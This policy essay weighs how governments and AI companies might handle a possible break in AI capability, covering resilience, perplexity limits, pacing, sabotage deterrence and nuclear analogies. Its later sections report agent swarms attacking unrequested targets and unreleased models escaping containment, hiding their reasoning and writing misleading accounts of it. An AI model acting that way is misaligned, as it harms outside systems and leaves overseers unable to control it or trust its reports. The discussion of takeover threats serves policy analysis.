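Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. Many of their measures would help even if the two are wrong about AI. Governments could hire more technical experts, fund research on how criminals use AI, require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI. They also favour open models, which anyone can download, and competition among AI companies. They recommend these more cautiously, because both could make it harder to control a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

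Narayanan and Kapoor compare the danger of an AI takeover to an asteroid. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement could settle whether a nuclear war will happen in the next decade, because that depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor think research may similarly show that the true risk of an AI takeover is zero, so they would fund that research before accepting burdensome restrictions. But astronomers could plan how long to keep measuring because they knew when the asteroid would arrive, whereas nobody knows the date of an AI threshold, if there is one.

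Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose non-proliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that these limits would do damage if AI is a normal technology. Thousands of applications could end up relying on one model, so a single flaw would expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access needed to study safety. A country that relied on restrictions would also be badly prepared when a model leaked.

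*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds a political argument against restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan think a restriction needs a stronger justification if it addresses harm that hasn't happened, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. For example, the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions on AI to gain only a few months, because open models closely follow the leading ones.

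They offer a precedent from computer security. For years, automatic tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, and because defenders had better access to their own systems, they came to rely on them. However, this precedent is about finding flaws, while the evidence for a leap in 2026 is strongest for building attacks and taking over whole networks. Their argument is more convincing for biology. A terrorist who gets good advice from an AI still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether the advice came from an AI or a textbook.

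Resilience is also slow to build. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it requires many agencies, legislators and companies to work together, which the American government does badly. If hospitals need years to become resilient and open models arrive within months, a delay of a few months would help but be far from enough. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, and describe testing before release as a modest measure that could give defenders time to prepare. A more basic objection is that resilience assumes somebody is left to recover, so planning to limit the damage is little use against a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

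People with opposite beliefs can also support similar policies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right precisely because AI is abnormal, which would make it especially dangerous to slow defenders while attackers speed up.

### Thresholds in company rules, and slowing down

The mildest measure for people who expect a break is a capability threshold. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests new models for it, and promises extra safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works this way, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such a promise is a small burden if the ability never appears. But the company usually writes the rule, runs the tests and judges the result, and it can be unclear whether a model has reached the threshold, as with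 Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a metric that all developers could share. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a lower score means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, and that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

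Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies measure it on different texts, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Written reasoning also makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for slower progress. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. One reason is that AI is speeding up AI research. Another is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, including those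 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Under Amodei's plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed laws that would include a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement.

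Critics attacked the plan from both sides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, in trying to set a good example by leading the field, also pushes its rivals to go faster, and that even its best practices are woefully inadequate. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, called such fears a distraction but also said that unsafe laboratories would have to shut down (Tom's Hardware, *Frontier AI employees alarmed*).

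Governments may be the larger obstacle. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". China has some reason to be suspicious, because the limits it would be agreeing to would help the United States stay ahead. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

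### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that voluntary limits can work, because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger the limits. They also reject a secret American project to build superintelligence first, because satellites would easily spot it and China would respond before it succeeded.

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects rival countries to threaten each other's AI projects, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, every other country is at its mercy. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Other governments therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. They could begin by spying, then secretly damage the training process, openly attack cooling or power systems, and as a last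 resort fire missiles at data centres. Burying a data centre would make it take three to five times as long to build and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff, so a government that understood these threats would not attempt the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep data centres vulnerable, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, to prevent attacks on those that are only running chatbots.

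The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important flaw. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while a saboteur has to strike before the feared event, based on uncertain intelligence. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that American and British aircraft confirmed the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive particles in paper filters. There is no equivalent way to detect superintelligence or self-sustaining AI research, which might look like ordinary fast progress even to the company doing it. As a result, a government could easily attack too early or wait too long.

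*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival governments spy and sabotage. Destroying a data centre would also be a dramatic escalation, and most past sabotage happened in wartime.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects any such standoff to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms keep changing what a project needs. It considers escalation a serious danger, but notes that an unrestrained race carries the same danger and that the threat of sabotage could at least gain time for safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades either. Their proposal is best understood as a way to gain time for agreements on inspection, and it is risky because countries could end up at war while they negotiate.

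### When a lead becomes decisive

These proposals respond to the fear that one country, company or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all the others. Such a lead would be a qualitative change, because the others could no longer resist effectively.

Such a lead could arise without a jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. If a thirty-year lead was enough for a country to overpower its neighbours in the industrial age, a three-year lead would be enough at ten times the pace, and a lead of less than four months at a hundred times. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, though he later revised the argument.

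If two rivals follow the same smooth exponential curve, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D), where L is the length of its lead in time and D is the doubling time.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.09 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | about 4,100 times |

Kokotajlo's argument depends on leads staying about as long as they are now. If the follower's AI also speeds up copying and spying, the follower's delay may shrink along with the doubling time, leaving the leader's advantage the same. A leader that keeps its best models secret is more likely to pull away than one that sells them to everybody. Either would also have to turn its advantage into weapons, factories or successful cyberattacks, which takes time.

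Belief in a decisive lead may be dangerous even if it is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was defeat. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times that limit.

#### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

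Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advanced AI, even if one country had far better AI than its rivals. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its opponent's weapons at once, disable the system that commands them, or shoot down whatever survived. AI might help with each task, but submarines would still be hard to find in a vast ocean, and the defender could respond with decoys, more weapons or better communications.

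To have a 95% chance of destroying all of 200 independently hidden weapons, an attacker needs a 99.97% chance of destroying each one. A leader would have to trust that figure without any realistic test of the whole attack.

The West Point essay reaches a similar conclusion and argues that hiding can work better than forecasts of perfect surveillance usually allow. In Ukraine, both armies have used decoys that imitate real equipment on radar and thermal cameras. AI could run underwater drones that sound like missile submarines. Widespread deception might discourage a first strike, because no attacker could be sure of its targets, but it could also lead governments to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

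Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a strong case that total domination is unlikely, but a country could gain a great deal without it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a complete monopoly on power from "subnuclear dominance", in which a cyberweapon or a new kind of drone lets a country subdue its rivals while their nuclear forces remain intact. Another reason for caution is that a government can feel unsafe even with thousands of warheads, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s. The threat of retaliation also offers little protection against an AI that no government controls.

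The argument still matters a great deal for policy. If a rival's lead in AI can't erase a country's nuclear deterrent, that country has less reason to race and much less reason to bomb data centres. Protecting nuclear command systems from hacking would then reassure both countries, however quickly AI advances.

### The Baruch Plan, uranium and software

People who want international control of AI often look back to 1946. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and dangerous atomic plants, inspect every country, and punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system worked. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons before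 working out the controls. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect.

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. The Americans did not want to disarm before inspections began, and the Soviets did not want to open their territory and stop their own bomb project while America kept a monopoly. Both governments understood that the bomb was a break with the past, but agreeing about the threshold was not enough to produce a treaty. The same problem of who goes first affects Amodei's plan, which asks China to trust limits while America protects its lead.

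Later efforts were more successful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between fifteen and twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Part of the reason is that a bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which come from large and expensive plants, and material used in one bomb can't be used in another. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original with its owner. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

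AI also has a physical bottleneck, the advanced chips needed to train and run large models. Hendrycks and colleagues would track those chips much as inspectors track uranium. But chip controls weaken over time because training becomes more efficient, so each chip can do more every year. Suppose controls hold a terrorist group to a thousandth of the computing power that a leading company used to train a dangerous model. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the group can match that model after 6.3 years. If it becomes ten times as efficient each year, the group can do so after three. Chip controls therefore can't last almost indefinitely, as a shortage of uranium can, but holding back small groups for several years would still be valuable, even if large companies and rival states catch up in months.

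Controlling the bomb also meant controlling people, through locks, orders and treaties. The West Point essay observes that AI safety requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers, and that private companies rather than governments lead the work.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects to comparing AI with a nuclear attack because the comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposes a comparison with nuclear winter instead, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world, including in countries that took no part in the war. AI may similarly do harm through disinformation and growing distrust, with no single moment of disaster. This is a good warning against watching only for one dramatic event. It is less convincing as a complete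 replacement for the nuclear attack comparison, because models that can take over a company's network unaided make a sudden attack more plausible than it was when the paper was written.

### What each mistake would cost

Governments have to choose policies before they know which view is right. The main outcomes are as follows.

| | If change is gradual | If a threshold is near |
|---|---|---|
| Govern as if change is gradual | Benefits spread widely and rules improve with experience, though some people suffer harm that stricter rules would have prevented | Safeguards arrive too late, and nobody can recall models that millions have downloaded |
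| Govern as if a threshold is near | Useful products arrive late, a few companies and agencies gain too much power, and defenders get less practice | Safeguards are ready and researchers have more time, but leaks, rivals or escalating sabotage could still defeat them |

Suppose unnecessary restrictions would do 10 units of harm, while failing to restrict AI before a threshold would do an extra 200. If p is the probability of a threshold, the expected harms are equal when 10 × (1 − p) = 200 × p, so p is just under 5%. Someone who thinks a threshold is more likely than that should prefer the restrictions.

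But the answer depends heavily on whether the restrictions work. If they prevent only a tenth of the extra loss, they save 20 units, and the break-even probability rises to 33%. If they make a catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, no probability is high enough to justify them. People who agree about the chance of a threshold can therefore still disagree about policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this sort of calculation because estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude and have no solid basis. They are right that it can't produce a reliable answer. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 10%, the calculation in the first example supports opposite policies depending on which estimate is used. It is still useful for finding measures that make sense at either probability, because they help under either view or have few downsides if they prove unnecessary.

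Several measures meet that standard:

- Companies report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who reveal dangers.
- Outside evaluators examine models during training as well as before release.
- Defenders get access to new hacking abilities before the public does.
- Suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.
- Companies protect their models from theft.
- Governments agree in advance on what evidence would lead them to tighten or relax the rules.

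Kapoor and Narayanan say both camps already agree on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action. Some followed in September, when the White House and six companies signed an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The agreement is voluntary, so it works only as long as the companies choose to follow it. The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

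### Release, withhold or stop training

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that in late 2026 many employees at the leading companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how common each opinion is.

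Releasing such a model would let defenders, scientists and independent critics use it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would generally want. It would also let attackers use it, and hospitals could not prepare in a few weeks. Even from a gradualist point of view, a short delay with early access for defenders looks better than immediate release.

Keeping the model inside the company reduces misuse by outsiders but, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An unreleased model can still escape its test environment, and Mills reports that unreleased models caused the Hugging Face attack. It can also keep speeding up AI research, which is where a self-sustaining loop would begin. Secrecy might make a later break more abrupt, because the public and the government would not see the models developed between one release and a much stronger one.

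Stopping training deals with the research loop more directly, though a company could still use its existing models to improve its software. If its rivals continue, a company that stops gives up its lead and perhaps its influence over safety standards. An agreement to stop needs an inspection system that nobody has yet built. OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

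Some employees favour a compromise in which companies sell the results of a model's work without letting the public use the model. For example, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it. The compromise suits such work much better than medicine or law, where customers need to ask their own questions. It would also let very few people control the strongest AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider one of the main dangers. Evaluators inside the companies would be useful under any of these choices, because they could examine a model months before its developer decided whether to release it.
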